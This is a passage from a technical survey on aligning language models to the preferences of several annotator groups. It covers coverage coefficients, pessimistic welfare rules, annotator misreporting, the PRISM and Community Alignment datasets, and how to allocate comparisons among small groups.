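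0.8 · 0.43 + 0.2 · 0.95 ≈ 0.53,

which corresponds to a gap of +0.12. As the data grow, the estimate converges to this value and the interval around it shrinks. With 100 comparisons and an estimate at this value, the lower end of a two-standard-error interval is −0.28, so a pessimistic egalitarian rule correctly rejects a. With 2,500 comparisons the lower end is +0.04, and the rule can choose a on the strength of a preference the minority does not have.

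Additional comparisons help only if the developer uses them to revise the cluster assignments. Recruiting more annotators with the same error rate does not help. Misassignment harms the minority cluster more than the majority cluster, because five minority annotators in a majority cluster of 975 would make up only 0.5 per cent of it.

Misassignment also distorts the coverage coefficient. If the minority has never judged a response but the five majority annotators have, the cluster's coefficient for that response is finite, so the minority appears covered even though all the information comes from the majority.

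### Groups as different weightings of shared objectives

Wrong group labels do less harm if the groups disagree only about priorities. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) assumes that a response's helpfulness, harmlessness or humour is the same for everyone, and that groups differ in how they combine these objectives. Annotators compare responses on one objective at a time. An annotator with the wrong group label therefore still gives valid information about helpfulness, and the mislabelling affects only the estimate of the group's priorities.

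Their main concern is computation, since optimizing a nonlinear welfare function directly means retraining the policy whenever the function changes. They give each group a target set, which contains all combinations of objective values that the group would find good enough. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives.
2. Average the objective values of all policies found so far.
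3. Set the new weights to point from this average towards the nearest point that lies in every group's target set.

The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Each round solves a linear problem. With the usual KL penalty, the solution is a weighted product of policies already trained on one objective each, so the targets can change without further training.

With n comparisons per objective and T rounds, the offline bound has a term of order √(B²m/T), where m is the number of objectives and B limits their rewards. It also has a term of order m^(3/2)·√(d/n) times a polynomial in 1/λ, where λ is essentially the smallest eigenvalue of any objective's comparison covariance. The data for every objective must therefore cover every direction, even though each linear problem uses a form of pessimism. A second theorem covers an objective that combines the groups' distances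 from their own targets, with an exponent q ≥ 1. Its bound also grows with the number of groups and with ζ^(−1/(2q)), where ζ is the smallest weight of any group. If that weight is 1 per cent and q = 1, ζ^(−1/(2q)) is 10.

The offline theorems take each group's priorities as known, so neither bound has a coverage term for groups. If a developer has to estimate those priorities from a few comparisons, uncertainty about a small group re-enters through the estimates. Xiong and Singh's language-model tests do not cover this case. With two groups, their method came closer to the targets than a max-min alternative in seven of ten settings, but they fixed the groups' priorities in advance and took the rewards from existing models.

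### Annotators who try to steer the policy

Annotators who know that their answers affect the policy may exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two labelers, whose reward weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). Response a is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second, so utilitarian welfare selects a if both answer honestly. If the first labeler, who prefers b, answers as if their weights were (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to them and utilitarian welfare selects b. The labeler only has to choose b over a in 68 per cent of comparisons instead of 56 per cent. Egalitarian welfare can also be manipulated, because a labeler can pretend to be the worst off under a response they want to avoid.

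A single labeler can do much more damage by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. In the paper's worst case, this reduces total welfare from nearly the largest possible amount to almost zero. (The proof adds up the labelers' rewards. For the mean, which is how the paper defines welfare, the absolute loss is k times smaller with k labelers.)

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The paper proves that, with k labelers, every such method loses at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case and may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof treats responses as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three candidates must always elect one fixed voter's favourite. That favourite may be worth 1 to the voter and almost nothing to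 anyone else, while the voter's second choice is worth almost 1 to everybody. Randomized rules do no better. Unlimited data and perfect coverage do not reduce this loss.

### A median instead of a mean

To get around this result, the paper assumes that a policy can set the average of each feature independently within a fixed range. Its algorithm estimates every labeler's weights and builds a confidence set around each estimate. It then selects the policy with the highest worst-case value over all the feature-by-feature medians that these sets allow.

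Suppose five labelers give a feature the weights −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1. The median is 0.5, so the policy raises the feature as far as it can. If the labeler with −2 reports −100 instead, the mean falls from −0.1 to −19.7, but the median stays at 0.5. With exact reports, reporting honestly is therefore a best strategy for every labeler.

With estimates from limited data, errors can change the sign of a median, and a labeler may gain from misreporting by up to

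C · κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ_i is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in labeler i's data. This is all-policy coverage, and pessimism does not remove it. The other labelers may report anything, so the policy that results from an honest report could be any policy at all. If one asks only that honesty be a best reply when everyone else is honest, the data need to cover just the policy that results when all are honest.

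When labelers report honestly, the bound on welfare loss has the two parts mentioned earlier. The first is the distance between the median and the mean, which is said to shrink as k grows. The second is the worst labeler's coverage term, here with an extra factor of k. Both parts are too optimistic for small groups.

The term that shrinks with k depends on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean. This is true of symmetric distributions but not in general, and it fails when a minority has strong preferences. For example, if 80 per cent of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 20 per cent give it −6, the median is 1 but the mean is −0.4. The algorithm then raises the feature, however many labelers there are, even though lowering it would increase average welfare.

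The coverage term has a different problem, because a median taken feature by feature needs data on each feature separately. For example, three labelers might have true weights (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and have judged only pairs that differ equally in both features. For a policy with average features (1, 1), the data determine the labelers' values of −1, 1 and 3, but not how each value divides between the features. The weights (−0.5, −0.5), (2, −1) and (−1, 4) fit the data equally well, and their median is −0.5 for each feature. The policy's pessimistic score is therefore −1 or lower, so the algorithm chooses a policy with features (0, 0), whose value is 0. The first policy is optimal, with an average value of 1, so the loss is 1 even though every labeler's data cover the optimal policy.

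### Do thin data make a group's reports more influential?

Under the pessimistic rules of Zhong and colleagues, the penalty depends on which pairs a party has judged, not on its answers. Exaggerating an estimate therefore raises the score by the full amount of the exaggeration, while thin data lower it by a fixed amount. The penalty for thin data makes it harder for a small group to promote a response and easier for it to block one.

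In the earlier example with four responses, the minority's favourite is b, and the utilitarian rule chooses a. To get b chosen, the minority must raise its estimated value for b from 1 to more than 1.6, which it can do by changing about three answers out of 25. If the minority had compared b with the reference 400 times, a and b would be tied under honest answers, and changing one answer would be enough.

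Blocking c, by contrast, gets harder as the minority compares it more often. Under the egalitarian rule, the minority can rule out c by making its pessimistic value for c negative. If its honest estimate is 0.7, this takes one changed answer with 33 comparisons of c, 7 with 100 and about 230 with 1,600. With fewer than 33, the group blocks c even when its annotators answer honestly, so an annotator who wants c accepted must exaggerate.

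Under the median rule, having little data from a group matters mainly when the other labelers are almost evenly divided. Suppose the weights are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1. If one of the labelers with weight 1 has no data, the median could be anywhere between −1 and 0.5, so its sign is unknown. If all the other labelers clearly agree on the sign, one missing estimate cannot change the median's sign.

The size of a group also affects how much influence each member has. If parties have equal weight, one of five annotators in a small group supplies a fifth of that party's data, while one of 975 in a large group supplies about a thousandth. An annotator from the majority could therefore gain influence by claiming to belong to the small group. This would cause the same bias as an accidental misassignment, except that the annotator could also choose which answers to exaggerate.

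## What do simulations and real preference datasets show?

The theorems show how fast the loss falls as data accumulate, but their constants are unknown or far too large. The designer of a simulation knows every party's true rewards, so can measure the loss exactly, at least for one invented problem.

### Twenty-four simulated parties

The current version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues includes such a simulation, with 24 parties in three clusters of eight. Parties in the same cluster have nearly the same preferences, differing in strength from the cluster's average by at most 5 per cent. There are three equally likely prompts with nine possible responses each, and 24 features, of which only three affect anyone's reward (so d = 24 and r = 3). Every comparison is between one of eight responses and the ninth, which serves as a reference. Each party spreads its comparisons evenly over the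 24 combinations of prompt and non-reference response. In each cluster, four parties supply n comparisons and four supply 2n, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000. The simulation is repeated 100 times at each value of n.

The paper's method estimates all parties together within a shared three-dimensional subspace and then maximizes pessimistic Nash welfare. The paper compares it with three baselines that don't use pessimism. One estimates each party's 24 weights separately. The other two fit a single reward model to all parties' comparisons. Of these, one counts every comparison equally and the other gives every party the same total weight.

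Joint estimation roughly halves the error in the parties' weights:

| Comparisons n | Joint estimation | Separate estimation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.399 | 0.622 | 0.64 |
| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.225 | 0.53 |

The published bound does not predict this gain. With these values of d, r and M, the main terms of the squared radius add up to about 38 for a shared subspace and 24 for separate estimation, so sharing should increase the error. Counting free parameters gives a better prediction. The joint model has 135 of them, or 5.6 per party instead of 24, which suggests an error ratio of √(5.6/24) ≈ 0.48. At least in this problem, sharing reduces the error with far fewer parties than the bound requires.

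The constants in the theory are looser still. For features and weights of this size, the factor 1/γ in the one-party radius is about 13,000. Zhong and colleagues instead multiply their radius by 2.6 (2.4 in another passage). With 2.4, all 24 confidence sets contained the true weights in 99 per cent of runs, against a target of 95 per cent. A developer with real annotators could not tune the constant this way, because they would not know the true weights.

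### What the simulated policies gain

The joint method had the lowest Nash loss at every sample size. Separate estimation improved with more data, but a gap remained for both pooled baselines because one reward model cannot represent three clusters with conflicting preferences.

The pooled policy's Nash welfare is only about 0.06 below the best policy's 9.2, of which 8.5 is the added constant C₀. Each cluster has a favourite response, worth at least 3 to its members and slightly negative to everyone else. A compromise response is worth 0.75 to two of the clusters and 0.5 to the third. In the pooled data, the compromise beats the reference about 84 per cent of the time, while each favourite beats it only about 74 per cent of the time, so with enough data the pooled model picks the compromise for every prompt. The best Nash policy gives each cluster its favourite on one of the three prompts,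 for average values of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.58.

The comparison with separate estimation changes two things at once, because only the joint method is pessimistic. It cannot show how much of the gain in welfare comes from pessimism, and the design gives pessimism little to do. The 24 feature differences are linearly independent, so the coverage coefficient works as in the one-hot case. A policy that never gives the reference response depends on three of the 24 combinations, with a weight of 1/3 on each, and

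c² = 3 · (1/3)² · 24 = 8.

Every party therefore has the same coefficient, about 2.8, for every such policy, apart from rounding. The parties with 2n comparisons have a smaller radius but no better coverage. Because the coefficients are equal, the simulation cannot show whether the worst-covered party determines the loss.

It also has no group small enough to make borrowing difficult, since each cluster supplies exactly a third of the comparisons and every party has seven others that want almost the same thing. A harder test would include one party with unusual preferences that has judged few of the responses the best policy gives.

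### When the larger party wins by volume

A second simulation by Zhong and colleagues tests the method for preferences without rewards. It has one prompt, three responses and two parties. Party 1 values the responses at 1, 0.1 and 0, and party 2 values them at 0.2, 1 and 0. Party 1 supplies n comparisons and party 2 supplies 2n, and each party's comparisons are spread evenly over the three pairs of responses. The simulation uses values of n from 400 to 4,000, with 500 repetitions.

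If the parties count equally, the first response beats the second by an average margin of 0.021. Pooling the raw comparisons gives two thirds of the weight to party 2, so the pooled estimate converges to the second response, which party 2 prefers. Collecting more data in the same proportion would not correct this, but reweighting the comparisons so that each party counts equally would, though it requires the party labels.

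The pessimistic method's loss falls towards zero, but slowly. At n = 4,000 the penalty for the closest pair is still 0.104, five times that pair's margin. If the estimates equal the true margins, the method gives the better response only 60 per cent of the time and has a loss of 0.008. The paper's check suggests that the penalty is too cautious here, because half of it was still large enough in at least 99.4 per cent of runs.

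### How many comparisons do small groups supply?

Real preference datasets are large overall but contain little data from many of the groups within them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. For Britain and the United States, the project recruited samples of 300 people matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The remaining participants came from 33 studies in other countries.

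Country and ethnicity labels can hide how narrow such a sample is. In PRISM, 94 per cent of the participants from the Middle East come from Israel, and the ethnic category "Other" combines Indigenous people with people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab. Treating either category as a party would give it a finite coverage coefficient even though some of its members contributed little data. Kirk and colleagues say their data are too sparse to test many combinations of traits.

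*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger data set, Community Alignment. The data set contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 per cent of them are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator picks one of four responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

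The paper gives the number of annotators in each group but not the number of comparisons. Multiplying by the overall average of 65 per annotator gives a rough idea:

| Group | Annotators | Comparisons (estimate) | Radius relative to France |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, everyone | 505 | 33,000 | 1 |
| India, aged 55 or over | 50 | 3,300 | 3 |
| Brazil, Black | 40 | 2,600 | 4 |
| Italy, very right-leaning | 9 | 600 | 7 |
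| Brazil, Indigenous | 2 | 130 | 16 |

The last column assumes that the radius shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and that all else is equal. France is the smallest of the five countries in the data set. The smallest group listed, Indigenous Brazilians, makes up 0.3 per cent of the 703 Brazilian annotators.

For the smallest groups, even the last column is too optimistic. The theory treats a party's comparisons as independent draws from one set of weights. If a group's members differ, a hundred more comparisons by the same two people will estimate those two people's preferences precisely but leave the group's average almost as uncertain as before. People without a basic command of English are missing altogether because the instructions were in English.

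*PLURAL* (2026), which presents a new data set for alignment with values around the world, calls PRISM too small for training country-specific versions of a model. PLURAL has 18,096 rows for India and 18,157 for Brazil. Community Alignment has more for both countries (53,988 and 32,648), even when counting only rows with prompts that the annotators wrote themselves. The case for PLURAL therefore depends on the content of its rows rather than their number.

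Another response is to use fewer features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) projects the difference between two responses onto 15 interpretable axes, then estimates a separate Bradley–Terry model for each of the 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment with at least 20 responses. Twenty choices can provide some information about 15 weights, but very little about 4,096. As with a shared subspace, though, the model misses anything the axes omit.

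### Do the pairs differ in ways the groups care about?

Even thousands of comparisons provide no information about a direction if the paired responses never differ along it, and PRISM's design makes this likely. Participants compare responses from different models only in the first turn of a conversation. After that, they compare two responses from the model they rated highest, and Kirk and colleagues found these responses more alike and their scores closer together. About 70 per cent of PRISM's 27,172 rating rounds are these same-model comparisons. A group with 1 per cent of the participants would supply about 270 rounds, and only about 80 would compare different models.

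Responses from different models may also be too similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries, using 60 everyday prompts. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each, chose among four responses. One was a language model's default answer, and the others were written to express contrasting values. The two main contrasts came from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

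People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. The 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, nearly all gave secular and self-expressive responses, and their range covered only 41 per cent of the participants' scores. On average, just 15 per cent of sets of four responses drawn independently from one model included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one that expressed survival values.

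The 41 per cent figure comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every choice in which a participant picked the default answer. Participants picked it 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance, so many people evidently like the usual style of answer. When Zhang and colleagues put these choices back, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but a sizeable part of every country's sample still leaned towards survival values.

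Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such uniform responses prevent learning. A language model labeled responses to PRISM's prompts, always favoring one chosen value. They varied only the source of the responses, which was a single model, PRISM's original 21 models, or a single model told to write four responses representing diverse values. They call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one sort of response makes another of the same sort less likely. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised training and direct preference optimization, beat the original model on the chosen value.

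| Value to learn | One model | 21 models | Diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Survival | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Secular-rational | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Self-expression | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

A rate of 0.5 means that training had no effect. The annotator had one consistent aim throughout, and the same language model judged the results, so differing opinions among annotators cannot explain the low rates. The first two columns lack pairs that differ in the value to be learned. Of the results in these data, this comes closest to demonstrating the coverage term directly.

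The covariance gives a rough estimate of the benefit of more varied responses. Suppose the two responses differ by 1 along some direction in a share q of a party's comparisons, do not differ along it in the rest, and no other feature interferes. Then the coefficient for a policy that moves one unit in that direction is 1/√q. The diverse prompt raised the share of response sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, which would lower the coefficient from 2.6 to 1.3. Halving the coefficient reduces the error as much as collecting four times as many comparisons.

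The experiment covers only two contrasts in values, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for diverse sampling is weaker than their evidence against the usual method. A group may also care about something missing from both the survey and what the model treats as "diverse values".

The survey also leaves it unclear who the parties should be. On these everyday prompts, the two contrasts explained much variation within each country but hardly any between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts were not political enough to bring out national differences. Whatever the reason, a developer who made each country a party would average out most of the disagreement before choosing a welfare function.

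Groups can also differ in the prompts they write. In PRISM, where participants chose their own topics, older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A group that seldom raises a subject supplies few comparisons about it, even if the answers would affect that group. These gaps were modest in PRISM, where only 11 per cent of the links between identity and topic were statistically significant, and 84 per cent of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as mixed as expected under random sampling.

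### Does a larger share of the data help a group?

Methods that optimize for the worst-off group date from 2024, when MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimization appeared. The most direct test of the bounds would vary the number of comparisons from one group, hold everything else fixed, and measure the result for each group, and some experiments come close to this.

Kirk and colleagues varied who chooses a language model. They drew panels of up to 100 people from PRISM's American sample, used each panel's average ratings to select one of the 21 models, and measured how well that model suited various parts of the population. Some panels were representative, while others contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Smaller panels more often chose a worse model. Panels of men served the population less well than representative panels of the same size. Panels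 of white people served the whole population better on average than representative panels did, but left non-white people worse off.

That last result illustrates the utilitarian problem, since the average improved while the excluded group lost. But the experiment only compares a group's normal share with no share, and the panel chooses among finished models instead of training one. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was a participant's first choice, among the responses shown, no more than 45 per cent of the time.

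Equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains models to answer as members of a given group would, using the same amount of data for each group. On all four base models, the gain from direct preference optimization was larger for Democrats than for Republicans and larger for women than for men.

The paper also measures how much more often a model picks a group's most common answer when told to represent that group than when told to represent another. The difference was 0.289 for Democrats and 0.246 for Republicans, but only about 0.04 for people with middle incomes and for the previously married, too little to distinguish from zero. Differences in data coverage may be the reason, or people with middle incomes may have no distinctive preferences for a model to learn. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

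The choice of which comparisons to use from a minority may matter as much as how many there are. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) scores a minority's pairs with a reward model trained on broad data. It removes the pairs that the model ranks the same way as the minority and gives lower weight to those ranked differently. The aim is to focus training on what sets the minority apart.

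Under the Bradley–Terry model, filtering out choices that the broad model already predicts can reverse a minority's apparent preference. Suppose a minority prefers a to b 70 per cent of the time and the broad model also prefers a. If the filter compares the model with each recorded choice, it deletes the 70 per cent in which a was chosen and keeps the 30 per cent in which b was chosen. A reward model trained from scratch on the remaining choices would learn that the minority prefers b. Starting from the broad model and using low weights reduces this risk, but the filter still makes noise look like disagreement, and a small group has few comparisons to correct it.

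### How large are coverage coefficients for language models?

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove a pessimistic guarantee that depends on a coverage coefficient in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, and ask whether that coefficient can be small for a language model. They infer an answer from two observations rather than estimating the coefficient.

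In an earlier training run by Bai and colleagues, the trained policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as probable under that policy as under the one it started from. Ye and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemma model on 15,000 prompts, treating the larger as the data collector for the smaller. The average KL divergence between them was 456.4. This is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so a typical ratio is about 10¹⁹⁸. Ye and colleagues conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings.

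Such figures arise because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If one model assigns each token 2.5 times the probability that the other does, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response reaches 456 after about 500 tokens.

Taken literally, a ratio of this size makes the guarantees that depend on it uninformative. The bound for preferences without rewards contains √(C*/n), where C* is a ratio of probabilities and n is the number of comparisons per party. If C* were e²⁵, that factor would fall below 1 only after n passed 72 billion, and the Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from all parties combined.

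For linear rewards, the ratio is only an upper limit. Let the initial model supply both responses in every pair and also serve as the reference policy, and let R be the largest ratio between the target policy's probability for a response and the initial model's. Then, for any weights θ,

(θ·(μ(π) − v))² ≤ R · θᵀΣθ,

so the squared coefficient is at most R. It can be far smaller. Two policies that give the same advice in different words may have an enormous ratio and nearly identical features. In the one-hot case, by contrast, the squared coefficient really is about as large as the ratio.

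Training on fixed data also works much better than a literal reading of the bound would suggest. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, a model trained on a fixed set of comparisons beat its starting point 88 per cent of the time, according to the preference model that had supplied the labels. This is consistent with the theory, which also guarantees performance relative to policies close to the data. A version that collected new comparisons during training did considerably better, beating the offline version 78 per cent of the time.

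A huge ratio is also little help in identifying which group has the worst coverage. If every group judges responses from the same model to the same prompts, the ratio is the same for all of them. The groups differ in how many comparisons they have made and, when prompts or responses vary between groups, in which directions those comparisons cover. The product Γ_m·c_m reflects both differences. Its absolute size depends on constants that are wrong by orders of magnitude in the simulation above, but when the same constants apply to every group, they cancel when one group's product is divided by another's.

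## How should comparisons be collected from small groups?

A developer needs only the ratios between the groups' errors to decide which groups to ask for more comparisons. Group m's error can be written as K·c_m/√n_m, where n_m is the number of comparisons the group supplies and K is the same for all groups. If we assume for now that new comparisons are of the same kind as the old ones, so that c_m stays fixed, then K does not affect the best way to divide the comparisons among the groups.

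### Dividing a fixed number of comparisons

Suppose the developer can pay for N comparisons in total. Under egalitarian welfare, if we ignore slack, the aim is to make the largest error as small as possible. All errors must then be equal, because otherwise moving a few comparisons to the party with the largest error would reduce it. Equal errors require

n_m = N · c_m² / (c₁² + … + c_M²).

Under utilitarian welfare, the aim is to minimize the weighted average of the errors, Σ w_m·K·c_m/√n_m. One more comparison from party m lowers this average by about w_m·K·c_m / (2·n_m^(3/2)). The best division of comparisons makes this reduction the same for every party, so n_m is proportional to (w_m·c_m)^(2/3).

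The two rules can lead to very different allocations. If one of 100 equally weighted parties is badly covered, with a coefficient of 10, and the rest have a coefficient of 1, that party should supply half of all comparisons under the first rule and 4.5 per cent under the second.

Suppose a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population and has c = 3, while the majority has c = 1. In units where K = 1, reducing both groups' errors to a target e takes 9/e² comparisons from the minority and 1/e² from the majority. If the developer samples in proportion to population, getting 9/e² comparisons from the minority takes 180/e² in total, and the majority supplies 171 times as many as needed. Targeted sampling takes 10/e² in total, one eighteenth of the proportional total.

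The table shows the errors for a fixed N, in units of K/√N.

| Division of labels | Minority's share | Minority's error | Majority's error | Population-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to population | 5% | 13.4 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| Minimizes the population-weighted average | 23% | 6.3 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Minimizes the equally weighted average | 68% | 3.7 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Minimizes the largest error | 90% | 3.2 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

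The third row applies to utilitarian welfare, which Zhong and colleagues define with equal weight for each party, regardless of size. Even the population-weighted average error, which gives the minority a weight of 5 per cent, is lowest when the minority's share of the comparisons is more than four times its share of the population. The first comparisons from any group reduce its error the most, and proportional sampling collects few from the minority.

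Most developers already have some data, and they can apply the first rule by collecting each new comparison from the party with the largest c_m²/n_m. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, 500 of them from the minority. If the developer collects the next 1,000 in proportion to population, the minority's error falls by 5 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if all 1,000 come from the minority.

Comparisons may also cost more in some groups than in others. Zhang and colleagues paid Community Alignment's annotators between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on country and education. If a comparison from party m costs p_m, the best division for the weighted average is proportional to (w_m·c_m/p_m)^(2/3), so a group at the top of that pay range would supply less than half as many comparisons as an otherwise identical group at the bottom. Prices change how many comparisons the budget buys, but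 not the division that minimizes the largest error.

### More labels or different pairs

So far the coefficients have been fixed, and the only remedy has been to collect more labels, which shrinks the confidence radius. The other remedy is to collect comparisons of different pairs, which can shrink the coefficients.

Choosing better pairs matters most for the groups in which annotators are hardest to find. The minority's coefficient, c = 3, may mean that only one in nine of its comparisons gives information about the direction that matters. If the developer replaces the other eight with relevant pairs, c falls to 1 and the minority has to supply 1/e² comparisons instead of 9/e². The total for both groups then falls from 10/e² to 2/e², and the minority's share falls from 90 to 50 per cent.

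Collecting more labels may achieve nothing if the wrong pairs of responses are being compared. When the responses came from a single model, every training method that Zhang and colleagues tried failed to steer the model effectively towards the chosen value.

### Choosing pairs before the policy is known

Zhong and colleagues describe active data collection as a complement to their own approach. The theory for choosing pairs comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing in advance which measurements to make. Given a pool of possible pairs, each with a feature difference x, the designer chooses what fraction of the comparisons to allocate to each pair. These fractions determine the comparison covariance Σ.

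A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of Σ, which minimizes the volume of the confidence set. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the pool, which makes the worst-covered pair as well covered as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two designs are the same and that this largest value then equals d, the number of features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives the full statement, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the theorem to rankings of longer lists.

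If the pool contains the difference between each response and the reference response to the same prompt, the theorem limits every policy's coefficient to at most √d, because μ(π) − v is an average of such differences. With 4,096 features, this limit is 64, which is too large to be useful for a small group. If the developer has already learned a five-dimensional shared subspace from larger groups, the limit is √5, or about 2.2.

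A developer who knew the target policy could do better than the D-optimal design by asking only about pairs that differ in the same direction as the policy's change. Suppose three kinds of pairs are available, in which one response is better by 1 in tone, in accuracy, or in both. The D-optimal design assigns a third of the comparisons to each kind, and the squared coefficient is 2 for a policy that improves both features by 1. Using only the third kind lowers it to 1, so half as many labels are enough. But if the best policy instead improves tone by 1 and reduces accuracy by 1, its coefficient is infinite when only the third kind is used, while its squared coefficient is 6 under the D-optimal design.

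The target is unknown because it depends on the rewards that the comparisons are meant to reveal. Jiang and Xie note that without any prior information about the target, it is best to explore all actions uniformly, which introduces a coverage factor equal to the number of actions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives an ideal allocation that also accounts for the size of each reward gap, since a pair with an obvious winner needs few comparisons. This allocation also depends on the unknown rewards, so a developer can approach it only as answers come in.

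Computing a design is comparatively easy. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) selects all pairs in advance with a standard optimization method, collects the labels in one batch and fits the reward model once. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that dividing a fixed budget into whole numbers of comparisons is a hard combinatorial problem, but that good approximations can be computed quickly.

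### A pilot and a second round

A developer who can collect data twice can use the first round to narrow down the policies that the second round has to cover. The procedure could have four steps.

1. **Pilot.** Ask every party about a broad set of pairs, chosen by a D-optimal design in a space with few dimensions. Give each party a minimum number of comparisons, whatever its size.
2. **Shortlist.** Estimate every party's rewards and keep the policies that could still be the best, which are those whose highest plausible welfare exceeds the best pessimistic score.
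3. **Second round.** Compute c_m and Γ_m for each party and each policy on the shortlist. Divide the remaining comparisons by the rule that fits the welfare function, and choose pairs that lower the largest coefficients. Where possible, show a party responses from a shortlisted policy next to responses from the reference.
4. **Choice.** Fit the rewards again and select the policy with the highest pessimistic welfare.

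In the earlier example with four responses, the existing data can serve as the pilot. Under egalitarian welfare, the highest plausible score is 0.7 for c, 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b, so c is the response most worth studying further. The majority's value for c is known to within 0.1 but the minority's only to within 0.8, so the second round should ask the minority about c. 75 such comparisons were enough to change the choice under all three kinds of welfare. If the minority slightly dislikes c, the same comparisons would probably reveal this, and the rule would keep the reference.

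The second round's pairs depend on the pilot's labels, which complicates the statistics. The simplest remedy is to fit the final rewards to the second round's labels alone. Those pairs are fixed after the pilot ends and before anyone labels them, so the bound of Zhu and colleagues applies unchanged. If the pilot used a fifth of the budget, discarding its labels widens the radius by about 12 per cent.

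Using both rounds together requires a bound that allows for adaptive choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove one for a single reward function. With T comparisons, the squared radius is of order

(d · log(e + C₂T/d) + log(2/δ)) / T,

where C₂ is a constant, so the price of adaptivity is a logarithmic factor. Given valid confidence sets for all parties, the three-bracket argument goes through as before, because it needs only that the sets contain the true weights. The welfare guarantees therefore survive, with a slightly larger radius.

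The pilot may leave the best policy off the shortlist, in which case the second round does little to improve that policy's coefficient, though a broad pilot at least keeps it finite. The published bound for a shared subspace assumes that all parties judge pairs from the same distribution. A targeted second round violates this assumption, so the developer would have to learn the subspace from the pilot or from larger groups and then hold it fixed. Using earlier answers to choose the next questions is acceptable, but discarding answers after seeing them is not, because it can reverse a group's apparent preference.

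### Evidence on dividing data between groups

The two-thirds power agrees with an older result about prediction. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group g as

σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n_g counts the group's own examples and n counts everyone's. They prove that the average error over a population with group shares γ_g is smallest when each group's share of the data is proportional to (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). For p = 1/2, the exponent is 2/3. If σ_g is the same for all groups, any group with less than an average share of the population should be overrepresented. A 5 per cent minority should supply about 12 per cent of the data.

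How much to oversample depends on the exponent p, which is often well below 1/2 in real data. Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five data sets. In one, an image task, p was 0.47 for one group and 0.54 for the other. In the other four, p ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, so extra data from a group reduced its error slowly. With p = 0.07, the best share for the 5 per cent minority is only 6 per cent.

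They also tested a version of the two-stage procedure on book reviews from two genres. They fitted the model to a pilot of 2,500 reviews per genre and used the fit to decide how to divide a new sample of one to eight times the pilot's size. Over ten trials, this division gave a lower average error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional sampling, without raising the overall error. However, the recommended division depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For the largest new sample, one genre's share ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent. A developer collecting preferences can avoid part of this problem, because c_m depends only on features and needs no fitted curve.

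More data from a group may not help that group at all. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on data sets of fixed size while varying one subgroup's share from 0 to 100 per cent. For some attributes, such as age in chest X-rays, the share made no difference to accuracy. But in a collection of skin images, a model trained without images from one source was almost 10 per cent less accurate on that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance predicted whether more data would help.

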